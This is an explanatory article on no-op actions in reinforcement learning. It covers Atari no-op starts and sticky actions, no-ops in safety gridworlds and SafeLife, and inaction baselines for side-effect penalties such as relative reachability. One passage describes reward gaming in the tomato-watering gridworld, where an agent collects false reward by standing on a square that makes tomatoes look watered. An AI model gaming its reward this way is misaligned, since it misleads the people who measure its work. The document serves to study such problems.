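Every agent has a lower median score with human starts, and the order of the agents changes too. Prioritized Double DQN, which replays its more informative experiences more often during training, has a lower median than the dueling and distributional agents with no-op starts but a higher one than both with human starts. Wang and colleagues found a similar reversal when they added prioritized replay to their dueling agent. Its median rose from 151.5% to 172.1% with no-op starts but fell slightly, from 117.1% to 115.3%, with human starts.

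Hessel and colleagues interpret the difference between the two tests as a measure of how much an agent has overfitted to its own past play. Their training procedure supports this interpretation, because training games also started with up to 30 no-ops, so the agent had already practised from the no-op starts used in the test. Training lasted 200 million frames and a game could last at most 108,000, so each agent played at least 1,850 games, or about 60 from each possible start.

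But a lower score from human starts doesn't show that the agent memorised a sequence of actions. An agent that responds sensibly to the screen may still play badly in parts of the game it has rarely seen, and some of the recorded positions may be harder than the opening. Differences in how often agents acted at random also complicate comparisons. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) lists human-start tests in which the original DQN acted at random 5% of the time, a version with prioritised replay 1%, and the tuned Double DQN agents 0.1%.

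### Why zero means random play

The percentages above come from a formula that van Hasselt and colleagues give as

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random),

where each term is an average score in the same game. Researchers use this formula because raw scores range from about 20 points in Pong to tens of thousands in Video Pinball. An agent that plays as well as a random one gets 0%, and *Deep Double Q-learning* still uses this scale.

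Zero on this scale is the average score of random play, so an agent that does nothing can land above or below it. In Tennis, random play averages −23.8 and the human tester scored −8.9. An agent that does nothing never serves and scores 0, which gives it a normalised score of 23.8/14.9, or about 160%. DQN scored −2.47 in the same study, or about 143%, which is well above human level but below the agent that does nothing. In Breakout, that agent also scores 0, but random play averages 1.7 and the human tester scored 31.8, so its normalised score is about −6%.

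DQN's developers also had to decide how often the random agent would act. They had it choose a new action every sixth frame, or ten times a second, on the grounds that a person can't press the fire button any faster. yobibyte asks why they then let DQN choose every fourth frame, or 15 times a second. The developers reported that letting the random agent choose on every frame made little difference.

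In Video Pinball, fast random play scores nearly as well as skilled play. It averages 16,257 points and the human tester 17,298, so a difference of about 1,000 points counts as 100%. Double DQN's 70,009 points become a normalised score of about 5,165%. This game contributes about 105 percentage points to Double DQN's mean of 330% over 49 games, which is one reason to prefer medians. yobibyte calculated that Double DQN's mean was 37% higher than DQN's with Video Pinball included and 19% higher without it. With human starts, random play beat the human tester in this game, which makes the denominator of the normalised score negative. *Prioritized Experience Replay* uses the denominator's absolute value, since otherwise an agent that did better than random play would get a negative score.

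How often a random agent does nothing depends on how many of its actions are no-ops. Wang and colleagues built a small maze of three corridors with five actions: up, down, left, right and a no-op. To test how well their dueling network coped with redundant actions, they added copies of the no-op to make lists of 10 and 20 actions, and the dueling network did better than a standard one. The extra no-ops don't change the best route through the maze. But an agent that chooses uniformly at random does nothing on four steps in five with 20 actions, up from one in five with the original five, so it would take much longer to reach a reward.

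## 2015 to 2018: sticky actions as an alternative to no-op starts

A no-op start varies only the opening of a game, so a program can still memorise a good sequence of actions for each opening. Machado and colleagues used such a program, the Brute, to argue for a different kind of randomness called sticky actions, in which the environment sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one.

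### The Brute

The Brute plays a game repeatedly, stores everything it has tried, and mostly replays its best attempt so far. It treats the whole history of an episode, meaning every action and screen so far, as the state. Two episodes that reach the same screen by different routes are in different states, so the Brute never applies what it learned on one route to the other. The histories form a tree, with the start of the game at the root and a new branch for each action tried.

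After each episode, the Brute works back from the end and updates the value of every action along the path. In a deterministic game, the update is

q̂(h, a) = r + γ max q̂(h′, b),

where h is a history, a is the action taken, r is the reward that follows, h′ is the longer history that results, and the maximum is over all actions b. An action that the Brute has never tried at that point has the value −∞. The experiments used γ = 1, so each value is simply the most points that the Brute has ever collected from there on.

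Suppose the Brute has played two very short games. LEFT, LEFT, FIRE earned 30 points, and LEFT, RIGHT, FIRE earned 50. After the opening LEFT, its stored values are 30 for LEFT, 50 for RIGHT and −∞ for every other action. It will therefore play LEFT, RIGHT, FIRE next time, unless one of its occasional random actions leads to a history it hasn't seen. From there, all actions are tied at −∞, so it picks among them at random until the game ends. If that game scores more than 50 points, the Brute will replay its sequence instead. One trial of each action is enough because the same history and action always lead to the same result.

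The Brute rarely takes random actions. In the experiments, the probability of a random action at a history it had visited n times was 0.005/log(n + 2), or about 0.7% on the first visit and 0.07% after a thousand (taking natural logarithms). Machado and colleagues justify this by observing that most individual actions in Atari games matter little, so it is worth following a promising line of play to its end.

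The Brute only needs to restart the game, while the search program in *Frog Soup* has to copy it in mid-play. Copying at every frame also quickly takes a lot of time and memory. In Frogger, the search program needed at least 1,320 further steps of simulation and 23 minutes to reach a score of 9, and it ran out of memory while searching for a score of 10.

In an earlier test, which Machado and colleagues cite, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

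### The sticky-action rule

Let a be the action that the agent chooses for frame t, and let Aₜ be the action that the emulator executes. With a repeat probability ς,

- Aₜ = a with probability 1 − ς,
- Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς.

Hausknecht and Stone had tested essentially the same rule in 2015, and ALE has offered it since version 0.5.0, released that June. The default is ς = 0.25. According to the Farama Foundation, this was the highest value at which human play-testers could not detect lag in the controls.

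If the agent switches to a new action and keeps choosing it, the old action continues for exactly k extra frames with probability ςᵏ(1 − ς). Machado and colleagues print this formula with ς and 1 − ς swapped. At ς = 0.25, the new action takes effect at once 75% of the time, one frame late 19% of the time and two frames late 5% of the time. The average delay is a third of a frame. With frame skipping, the emulator makes a new random draw on each frame until the new action takes effect, so an action chosen for four frames has a 0.4% chance of never taking effect.

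These short delays are enough to disrupt a memorised sequence. If an agent changes its action 20 times, the chance that every change takes effect on the intended frame is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

Under this rule, NOOP still means no input, but choosing it no longer guarantees that the console receives none. After a LEFT, choosing NOOP centres the joystick on the next frame with probability 0.75 and otherwise sends LEFT again. The result is certain only if the previous action sent was also NOOP.

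### Five games with and without sticky actions

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning algorithms, DQN and Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST features. The second estimates the value of each action from hand-designed descriptions of the coloured shapes on the screen. Each algorithm trained for 50 million frames with all 18 actions, a frame skip of five and a limit of five minutes per game. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training, with 24 runs each for the Brute and Sarsa and five for DQN. Each cell gives the score in the deterministic game, then the score with ς = 0.25.

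| Game | The Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute beats both learning algorithms in Asterix and Space Invaders. It does badly in Freeway, probably because random play rarely gets the chicken all the way across the road, which it must do to earn a point. With sticky actions, the Brute comes last in all five games and loses 62% to 96% of its score in every game except Freeway. DQN's score falls by 11% in Asterix and changes by no more than 3% in the other games.

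The agents trained and were scored with sticky actions, so the Brute had a chance to adapt. Machado and colleagues also gave it a version of the update that averages over the outcomes it has seen for each action. This didn't help much, presumably because delays keep producing histories it hasn't encountered.

Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially affect only the Brute. They wanted a rule that would not hinder algorithms that don't rely on determinism. DQN's results fit that aim well, but Sarsa's fit it less well, because its scores fall by 10% to 19% in every game except Freeway. The drops in Asterix and Space Invaders are too large to attribute to chance, given how little Sarsa's average varied over 24 runs. Either Sarsa was exploiting determinism a little, or sticky actions make those games somewhat harder.

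*Dopamine* (2018) introduces a software framework that turns on sticky actions by default for experiments with agents such as DQN and Rainbow. The paper reports that sticky actions usually lower scores, although Rainbow's score in Space Invaders seemed to rise. Rainbow scored higher than DQN with or without them.

Sticky actions don't hurt an agent that has learned to stand still, because repeating a NOOP gives another NOOP. In Tennis and Pitfall, random exploration brings more penalties than rewards, and Machado and colleagues note that many simpler agents learn to stay put. With sticky actions, Sarsa averaged −0.1 in Tennis and 0.0 in Pitfall after 200 million frames, while DQN, which kept playing, did much worse in both.

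### The case against no-op starts

Machado and colleagues grant that no-op starts have one advantage. No-op starts don't interfere with the agent's choices, so every action takes effect on the frame for which the agent chose it, which sticky actions don't guarantee.

Their first objection is that the effect of the opening no-ops varies from game to game, and that there is none in Freeway. They don't explain why, and Freeway isn't on the Farama Foundation's list of games that stay frozen until a button press. Hausknecht and Stone's experiment seems to contradict the claim about Freeway, which was presumably among the 61 games they tested, because memorizing-NEAT's score changed in every game except Pitfall. But that experiment used waits of up to 499 frames, and 30 no-ops may be too few to matter in Freeway.

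They also object that the game remains deterministic after the opening, so that methods like the Brute still do well. They report no experiment on this last point, but a rough calculation supports it. Fifty million frames contain at least 2,777 games of up to five minutes, or about 90 for each of the 31 possible starts. The Brute's tree would split into at most 31 smaller trees as soon as the screens differed, each as deterministic as the original. The Brute would learn more slowly, but it could still memorise a good sequence for each start. With sticky actions, the tree can split again whenever the agent changes its action.

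A no-op start works only if the action list includes an action that lets time pass without steering the game, and the game changes while the agent waits. ALE meets the first condition by listing the centred joystick as an action, but it can't ensure the second, which depends on how each game was programmed. Play in Breakout, for example, doesn't begin until the agent presses FIRE, however many no-ops come first.

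Sticky actions need neither condition. The rule refers only to the previous action, so it would work on a grid where the agent can only move north, south, east or west, and renumbering the actions would not affect it. The first action of an episode has no predecessor, so an implementation must specify one. Stable-Baselines3 uses NOOP, which means the agent's first choice may turn into a no-op.

### Q*bert and the other alternatives

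Machado and colleagues use the game Q*bert to compare sticky actions with random delays, in which each new action takes effect after a random amount of time. The player's character hops around a pyramid of cubes, and one wrong move at the edge can send it off the side and cost a life.

Suppose the character is hopping towards a cube at the edge and must stop there. The agent can stop it with NOOP, because the character stays on its cube when the joystick is centred. Under sticky actions, if the agent switches to NOOP four frames before the landing, the old action is still in force at the landing with probability 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. Under random delays, the old action continues after the switch until the delay has passed, so the character is more likely to hop again and fall.

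Machado and colleagues weigh up four other ways of adding variety.

| Method | How it works | Their main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Human starts | The episode begins at a point taken from a person's play | The game is deterministic afterwards, and scores from different starts are not comparable |
| Random action noise | A random action occasionally replaces the agent's choice | One bad action can ruin a good policy, as at the edge in Q*bert |
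| Random frame skips | Each action lasts a random number of frames | The agent cannot react while an action lasts, yet each new action still takes effect immediately |
| Asynchronous environment | Communication between agent and environment has unpredictable delays | Results are hard to reproduce on other hardware, and with fast enough communication the game is deterministic again |

The problem with comparing human starts is clearest in Pong, where an agent can score 21 points in a full game but not in one that begins halfway through. Methods that vary only the start also still let agents exploit bugs. Machado and colleagues mention a bug in Q*bert that an agent can trigger with a perfectly timed sequence of actions.

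Random frame skips are most similar to sticky actions, but they require the agent to use frame skipping. They also complicate discounting, because the same number of decisions can cover different amounts of time.

Besides sticky actions, Machado and colleagues recommend ending an episode only when the game is over, not when the agent loses a life. They also recommend tuning an algorithm on one set of games and testing it on others, and scoring agents on their last episodes of training. This scoring method removes the separate evaluation episodes for which DQN's developers had designed the no-op start.

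### What researchers use now

Sticky actions have not replaced no-op starts, partly because the two settings belong to different layers of software. Castro lists the repeat probability as an option of ALE itself and the maximum number of no-ops as an option of the wrappers around it. Gymnasium's wrapper, Dopamine and CleanRL (another library of learning algorithms) all allow up to 30 no-ops by default. A researcher who applies one of these wrappers to a game with sticky actions enabled gets both kinds of randomness, perhaps without intending to.

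In version 0.11, ALE's maintainers cut the number of registered Atari environments from 960 to 210, keeping two versions of each game. The Farama Foundation describes NoFrameskip-v4, which has no sticky actions, as the most popular. The other version, v5, repeats actions with probability 0.25. It only partly follows the practices that Machado and colleagues recommend, though the documentation presents it as following them. Machado and colleagues used all 18 actions, while v5 uses the shorter action lists by default.

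The maintainers' advice is inconsistent. In their specifications, they strongly encourage researchers to keep the repeat probability at 0.25. In April 2025, they added a faster way to run many games in parallel, and the Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* gives its defaults as up to 30 no-ops and a repeat probability of zero. Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers* lists the same two defaults. EnvPool, another library for running games in parallel, also uses them. It follows Gym's NoFrameskip-v4 settings, even though the names of its games end in "v5".

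| Software | Opening no-ops by default | Sticky actions by default |
|---|---|---|
| ALE, v5 games | none, unless a wrapper adds them | on (0.25) |
| ALE, NoFrameskip-v4 games | none, unless a wrapper adds them | off |
| ALE's parallel environment | up to 30 | off |
| Stable-Baselines3 | up to 30 | off |
| EnvPool | up to 30 | off |
| Dopamine | up to 30 | on |

Recent papers vary just as much in how they use sticky actions. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) closely follows Machado and colleagues. It uses a repeat probability of 0.25, all 18 actions and episodes that end only when the game ends, but it keeps separate test phases. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) uses sticky actions in only some runs.

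Some researchers combine sticky actions with no-op starts, which Castro considers especially effective against memorised sequences. *VS-Bench* (2025), a test of models that take both images and text, runs Pong with a repeat probability of 0.25 and 1 to 30 opening no-ops, which it calls "STAY". It describes these settings as common practice in work such as DQN, but the original DQN tests used only the no-ops.

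*Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) also uses both sticky actions and no-op starts. Its v5 games repeat each action for four frames by default, and a wrapper repeats that four times, so each of the agent's actions lasts 16 frames, about a quarter of a second. Thirty opening no-ops would take either two or eight seconds, depending on the order of the wrappers.

*AtariBench* (2026), which also tests models on images and text, turns sticky actions off to remove the randomness they add. The game pauses while a model chooses an action, so a slow model doesn't go through a run of no-ops as a slow human player would.

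*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) labels its Freeway runs without sticky actions "Deterministic" and some of its Pong runs without them "Opponent reactive". A game with a reactive opponent can still be deterministic, since the same actions from the same start produce the same reactions.

No-op starts are still used on the 100,000-step benchmark, which gives an agent just under two hours of play in each of 26 games. At four frames per step, that is 400,000 frames, compared with 200 million for DQN. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) notes that all the games in this benchmark are deterministic. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) starts its episodes with up to 30 no-ops, using the Stable-Baselines3 wrapper.

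*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) tests agents that train inside a learned simulation of a game, and scores each one over 20 episodes of the real game. For Simulus, one of the systems, it adds up to 30 opening no-ops in every game except Pong, "to avoid repeated trajectories". Without some variation, an agent that always picks its top-rated action could play the same game 20 times. In Breakout, the agent draws its actions at random from its policy instead of always picking the top-rated one. The paper doesn't explain this exception, but opening no-ops might add no variety in a game that waits for FIRE.

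## 2017 to 2019: adding a no-op to gridworlds

ALE could list the Atari joystick's rest position as an action, but a gridworld isn't based on a physical controller, so its agent can wait only if the designer adds an action for waiting. DeepMind's safety gridworlds had no such action in 2017, but two of them gained an optional one in 2019.

### Four moves

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented a set of small environments for testing whether agents behave safely. Each is a grid of at most ten by ten squares, including walls. At each step the agent tries to move left, right, up or down, and it stays where it is if a wall or another obstacle blocks the way. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. Besides the reward, each environment has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that scores the behaviour the designers actually want.

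The code that DeepMind published matches this description. Its tests for most of the environments check that the action numbers run from 0 to 3. Human players use the four arrow keys and a key for quitting. The underlying game engine can send a no-op when a player waits too long. According to a comment in the code, this setting has no effect, "as we don't have a noop", so the game waits for the next key.

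Leike and colleagues say that an agent that does nothing is safe in their environments, though it may score lower than one that finishes its task unsafely. They also discuss measuring side effects against an "inaction" baseline, which they describe as the final state if the agent had never been deployed. This is close to the switched-off definition and doesn't require a no-op action.

In the off-switch environment, the agent has to cross a square that turns it off, or "interrupts" it, with probability 0.5. An interrupted agent stays there until the episode ends. No no-op was available, so the programmers replaced every action of an interrupted agent with UP, which leaves it in place because there is a wall above the square ("it's a hack", they wrote in a code comment). UP is a movement command, but on that square it meets the switched-off definition.

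### The change of April 2019

DeepMind's change log for version 1.3, dated 30 April 2019, lists "optional NOOPs" for two environments. One is the conveyor belt, which has a sushi version and one where a vase breaks at the end of the belt. The other is based on the puzzle game Sokoban, and the agent has to get past a box without pushing it where it cannot be moved back.

In the conveyor-belt code, the no-op option is off by default. Turning it on extends the action numbers from 0–3 to 0–4, so NOOP comes last, not first as in Atari. The option only changes the list of actions offered to the agent, and the game can carry out a NOOP either way. DeepMind's test of the no-op creates the environment with the option off, sends two NOOPs, and checks that the belt runs as usual.

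The same test includes the description "noops don't impact any rewards or game states", but it expects the object to be two squares further along the belt after two no-ops. The description is accurate only if "game states" excludes the belt's own movement. The belt moves whenever the program receives an action, including NOOP. As in ALE, time passes in the game when a no-op is sent, but not when no action is sent.

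In the box environment, nothing moves unless the agent pushes it, so a no-op should leave the whole board unchanged. The action labeled "no-op" therefore meets the no-change definition in this environment but not in the other.

The change log gives no reason for the addition. Judging by the dates and the choice of environments, DeepMind probably added the no-op so that researchers could compute side-effect penalties that assume one, though it may have had other reasons. DeepMind's overview lists both environments under "avoiding side effects". DeepMind had added the conveyor belt in June 2018 to accompany Krakovna and colleagues' paper on relative reachability, a penalty of this kind. That month's change log cites the paper as "Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability". By December 2019 its title included "stepwise", which refers to a comparison with doing nothing for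 one step.

### Walking into a wall

An agent with only four moves can still stay in place by walking into a wall. The table shows which moves have this effect on each square of an empty three-by-three room with walls on all sides.

| | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | up, left | up | up, right |
| **Middle row** | left | none | right |
| **Bottom row** | down, left | down | down, right |

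On eight of the nine squares, at least one move has no effect, but in the centre every move takes the agent to another square. Each of the four moves is blocked on only three squares, so to wait, the agent has to choose its move according to its position, whereas a real no-op is the same action on every square.

The problem grows with the room, because an empty room of n by n squares, with n at least 2, has (n − 2)² squares with no blocked move. In a ten-by-ten grid with a border of walls, the largest possible room is eight by eight, and 36 of its 64 squares have no blocked move.

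Relabelling the moves doesn't solve this. Action 0 could mean "up" along the top wall and "left" along the left wall, where the wall blocks the agent, but in the centre no move keeps the agent in place.

An agent in the centre can step away and be back after two steps, or after three if it walks into a wall on the way, but it can't still be in the centre after one step.

DeepMind's tests use both substitutes. One test checks what happens when the agent leaves the conveyor-belt object alone by moving the agent alternately right and left, four times each. After these eight actions, the agent is back where it started and the object has reached the end of the belt, just as after eight no-ops. But after an odd number of these moves, the agent is one square away from where no-ops would have left it.

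The boat-race environment is a three-by-three room with a wall in the centre, so exactly two moves are blocked from each of the eight open squares. In a test labelled "StationaryOnNonRewardTile", the agent starts in the top left corner and tries to go up and then left. It doesn't move, but it loses a point for each attempt.

In the original vase and sushi games, the agent starts against the top wall, so repeating UP has the same effect as repeating NOOP. An experimenter could therefore use UP to find out what happens if the agent does nothing from the start. Once the agent has walked into the middle of the room, UP no longer substitutes for NOOP. Another variant of the game starts the agent one row lower, where its first UP is an ordinary move.

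### Other grids

A 2026 port, described in MASA's *Safety Gridworlds*, includes the conveyor belt and the box game, the two environments that DeepMind had given an optional no-op, but offers only the four moves. MASA expresses safety as a cost for unsafe events and can cap the total cost, in one example at zero. This limit doesn't compare the agent with an inactive one, so it doesn't need a no-op. Action 0 in this port means "move right", so wrappers that send action 0 as a no-op won't work with it.

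Another extended version, levitation-opensource's *ai-safety-gridworlds*, instead adds the no-op option to more environments and gives human players keys for it. It also lets the direction an agent faces depend on its last movement. If a blocked move counts as a movement, walking into a wall turns the agent without changing its square, so a blocked move is no longer equivalent to a no-op.

Some gridworlds have had an explicit no-op in their standard action list, as Crafter does. Jazlab's *Module moog.action_spaces.grid*, which documents an action list for simple games, gives five actions: left, right, up, down and "do-nothing". Each is a pair of numbers, and do-nothing is (0, 0), with the comment "Do not move". A designer can choose whether the numbers set the agent's velocity or the force on it. Do-nothing stops the agent if they set velocity, but if they set force and there is no friction,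 a moving agent continues at the same speed, contrary to the comment.

### SafeLife

Most of the 2017 gridworlds stand still when the agent does. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, introduced a grid that mostly doesn't. Its squares follow Conway's Game of Life, a set of rules under which patterns of living and dead cells change by themselves. At every step:

- a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive,
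- a living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies,
- every other cell stays as it was.

A cell's neighbours are the eight cells around it. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing unwanted ones, and is tested on whether it damages other patterns along the way.

SafeLife has nine actions, according to the software package's page, *Safety benchmarks for reinforcement learning*. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) write that the agent can move in one of four directions, create or destroy a cell in one of four directions, or do nothing. This makes nine if a single action per direction both creates and destroys cells: four moves, four create-or-destroy actions and the no-op.

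An explicit no-op matters more in SafeLife than in a walled room because the board wraps around. An agent that walks off the right-hand side reappears on the left, so it can't stay in place by moving into an edge. Levels can contain walls, but these don't help an agent in an open area.

Doing nothing in SafeLife still affects the board, because the agent freezes the eight cells around it so that none can come alive or die. Wainwright and Eckersley needed this rule because a single new cell would otherwise die of isolation before the agent could place another beside it.

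Suppose three living cells form a horizontal row. Left alone, they become a vertical row at the next step and a horizontal row again at the step after. If the agent stands on the square directly to the left of the row and chooses the no-op, the right-hand cell still dies and two new cells still appear above and below the middle one, but the agent's presence freezes the left-hand cell, so it survives. The result is four living cells in a T shape instead of a vertical row of three.

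The no-op in SafeLife therefore meets the no-input definition, but it meets the no-change definition only when the rest of the board is stable. Whether it meets the switched-off definition depends on whether an agent that has been turned off still freezes its neighbours. It presumably does if its body stays on the board, but if "off" means that the agent is absent, the three cells keep alternating.

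### What the extra action changes

Adding a no-op can make new behaviour possible, including unwanted behaviour. In DeepMind's tomato-watering environment, the agent is supposed to keep tomatoes from drying out, but its reward depends on how the tomatoes look. One square makes every tomato look watered while the agent stands on it. The square has walls on three sides, so three of the four moves keep the agent there and let it collect the false reward at every step. If the square were in the open, the agent would have to keep stepping off and back on, and adding a no-op would double the false reward it could collect.

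In a fixed maze where the agent loses a point for every step until it reaches the goal, adding a no-op doesn't change the best route, because using it only wastes a step.

Only some comparisons with inaction require a no-op. To score side effects in SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley copy the starting board and advance it for as many steps as the agent played, without any agent actions. Because some boards contain random elements, they then run both this board and the agent's final board for 1,000 more steps and compare the average patterns. They do this from outside the game, so the method works whether or not the agent has a no-op.

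They consider this kind of full simulation suitable for scoring an agent but not for training it. An agent without a simulator learns what its actions do by taking them, so a penalty used in training is much easier to compute if doing nothing is one of those actions. Turner and colleagues assume a no-op, ∅, for this reason. Their penalty compares the Q-value of the agent's action with that of ∅ in the same state.

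To train an agent with that penalty in MASA's port, a researcher would have to add a fifth action or use one of the four moves as ∅. The formula would still work with "up" as ∅, but in the middle of a room it would penalise the agent for acting differently from one that walks up.

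## 2017 to 2019: the no-op as the point of comparison in relative reachability

Researchers were comparing agents' behavior with inaction before DeepMind's gridworlds had a no-op. They wanted a general way to discourage side effects, so that designers wouldn't have to list everything an agent should leave alone. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to carry a box across a room with a vase in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the agent has no reason to walk around the vase. Breaking the vase is a side effect because the task doesn't require it.

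Penalising every irreversible change equally doesn't work, because some tasks require such changes. For example, an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. If the penalty depends only on whether the agent can restore the starting state, it reaches its maximum when the first egg is broken, and the agent receives no further penalty for setting the kitchen on fire.

The general remedy, as Krakovna (2019), in the talk *Measuring side effects*, set it out, is to measure the disruption and subtract it from the task reward:

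penalised reward = r − β d(s; s′).

Here r is the task reward, s is the current state and s′ is the baseline state. The deviation d measures how much worse s is than s′, or how different, and β sets the weight of that deviation. With β = 10, a deviation of 0.5 reduces the agent's reward by five points. The designer has to choose both a baseline and a deviation measure, and the no-op is used to define the baseline.

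### Never turned on, or off for one step

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed comparing the world with one in which nobody had succeeded in turning the system on. To give this a definite meaning, they suppose that the system starts only if a signal travels along a wire and through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X the event that it doesn't. One of their measures of impact is

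R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|,

where V is a combination of values for a very large number of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and the maximum is over all such combinations. If one combination has a probability of 0.20 with the system off and 0.23 with it on, and no other differs by more, then R is 0.03. The system multiplies R by a constant and subtracts the result from its score on the task.

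This definition doesn't refer to an action list, so it can't depend on which action is labelled "no-op". The designer still has to keep some differences between the system being on and off from counting as impact. The system's own electricity consumption can't be one of the variables, because it always differs between the two cases. If the system failed to start, people who noticed would probably try again, and Armstrong and Levinstein want the comparison to exclude those attempts. They also suggest sealing the system in a box so that nobody can see whether it is running. Otherwise, people's reactions to a running system would count towards its impact even if it did nothing.

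The no-op that Krakovna and colleagues assume in effect turns the agent off for a single step. This differs from never deploying the agent, because the agent may have been on for a hundred steps before and may be on again afterwards. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a deployed agent can also affect its environment just by being there. The SafeLife agent, for example, freezes the cells around it even during a no-op.

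In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that switching an agent off is "not straightforward to represent as a policy" if the environment doesn't supply a no-op. They treat the choice of a default policy as outside the scope of their work and assume that someone has already made it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still makes this assumption when it defines a related penalty for an environment with "a distinguished baseline action".

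### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues compare three choices of baseline state at time t:

- The starting-state baseline is the state in which the episode began.
- The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted at time t if the agent had taken only no-ops since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted at time t if the agent had taken a no-op in place of its last action.

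Relative reachability originally used the inaction baseline. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise baseline in *Conservative Agency*, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of it in the 2019 revision of their relative reachability paper.

The vase version of DeepMind's conveyor belt shows how the baselines differ. The belt has five squares, and the vase breaks on the fifth. The agent starts two squares above the belt and can rescue the vase by moving down twice, because the second move pushes it off the far side. Suppose the agent rescues the vase and then takes only no-ops.

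| Step | Actual position of the vase | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (down) | square 2 | square 1 | square 2 | square 2 |
| 2 (down) | off the belt | square 1 | square 3 | square 3 |
| 3 (no-op) | off the belt | square 1 | square 4 | off the belt |
| 4 (no-op) | off the belt | square 1 | broken | off the belt |
| 5 (no-op) | off the belt | square 1 | broken | off the belt |

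Taking the vase off the belt makes the state differ from the inaction baseline for the rest of the episode, but from the stepwise baseline only at step 2. After that, a no-op leaves the vase off the belt, so the state matches the stepwise baseline as long as the agent does nothing.

Turner and colleagues relate each baseline to an assumption about what keeps the environment in good order. The starting-state baseline makes sense if the environment was in good order at the outset, but it can penalise an agent because a clock's hands have moved. The inaction baseline makes sense if processes already under way at the start will put the environment in good order. The stepwise baseline also allows those processes, including people, to respond to what the agent has done.

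The baselines differ in where they need a no-op. The starting-state baseline doesn't need one. The inaction baseline needs one only in the sequence of states that follows from the start if the agent never acts, so repeated UP moves could stand in for it in the original conveyor-belt rooms. The stepwise baseline needs a no-op in every state the agent might reach, including those where no wall blocks a move.

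### From reachability to relative reachability

The deviation measure has to express how bad it is to be in s when the baseline is s′. Krakovna and colleagues base theirs on reachability, which describes how easily the agent can get from one state to another:

R(x; y) = max E[γᵣᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events and the maximum is over all policies. The discount γᵣ makes distant states count as less reachable. With γᵣ = 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.97, and one that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γᵣ = 1, reachability is simply the highest probability of ever getting there, however long it takes.

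The simplest penalty that uses this quantity is unreachability, 1 − R(s; s′), which depends only on whether the agent can still get to the baseline state. Relative reachability considers every state x in the environment:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where |S| is the number of states and the sum is over all x. For each x, the formula takes its reachability from the baseline state and subtracts its reachability from the current state. If the result is negative, because x has become easier to reach, the formula counts it as zero. The penalty is therefore the average loss of reachability over all states.

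If an agent knocks over a vase that it can't repair, it loses access to every state in which the vase is whole. If it can repair the vase, undiscounted relative reachability may be zero, since all those states are still reachable. Discounted relative reachability is positive, because repairs take time.

Krakovna and colleagues also test a variant that replaces max(…, 0) with the absolute value, so it penalizes the agent for gains in reachability as well as losses.

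### Two vases and four states

A small example from the appendix of their paper has two vases, A and B, and an agent that can break either one. There are four states: both vases intact, only A broken, only B broken, and both broken. Suppose the baseline is the state with both intact and the agent has broken A. It can no longer reach "both intact" or "only B broken", but it can still reach the other two states. With γᵣ = 1, the penalty is

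(1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5,

taking the states in the order given above. If the agent breaks B as well, "only A broken" also becomes unreachable, and the penalty rises to 0.75. Unreachability is 1 in both cases, since the agent can't get back to two intact vases either way. Discounting changes relative reachability only slightly here. With γᵣ = 0.99, the penalty for breaking A is (1 + 0.99)/4, or 0.4975.

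The calculation takes for granted that the no-op leaves both vases alone. Suppose a programmer attached the label to the wrong entry on the action list, so that the supposed no-op breaks A. The effects of the actions remain the same, but the baseline after one step is now "only A broken". The penalties after the agent's first action, with γᵣ = 1, would be:

| State after the first action | If the no-op leaves the vases alone | If the "no-op" breaks vase A |
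|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 0 | 0 |
| Only A broken | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only B broken | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With the wrong label, the agent can break A without penalty. The penalty for breaking B is half what it was, because it counts the loss of an intact B only in states where A is broken.

### How the experiments worked

Krakovna and colleagues tested 24 penalties, combining each of the three baselines with each of eight deviation measures. Two measures were versions of unreachability and four of relative reachability. The other two used attainable utility, a related measure based on how much reward the agent could obtain from other tasks.

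The agents used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate Q-value for each action in each state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. The probability of a random action fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 9,000 episodes and stayed at 0 for the last 1,000. The results are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds.

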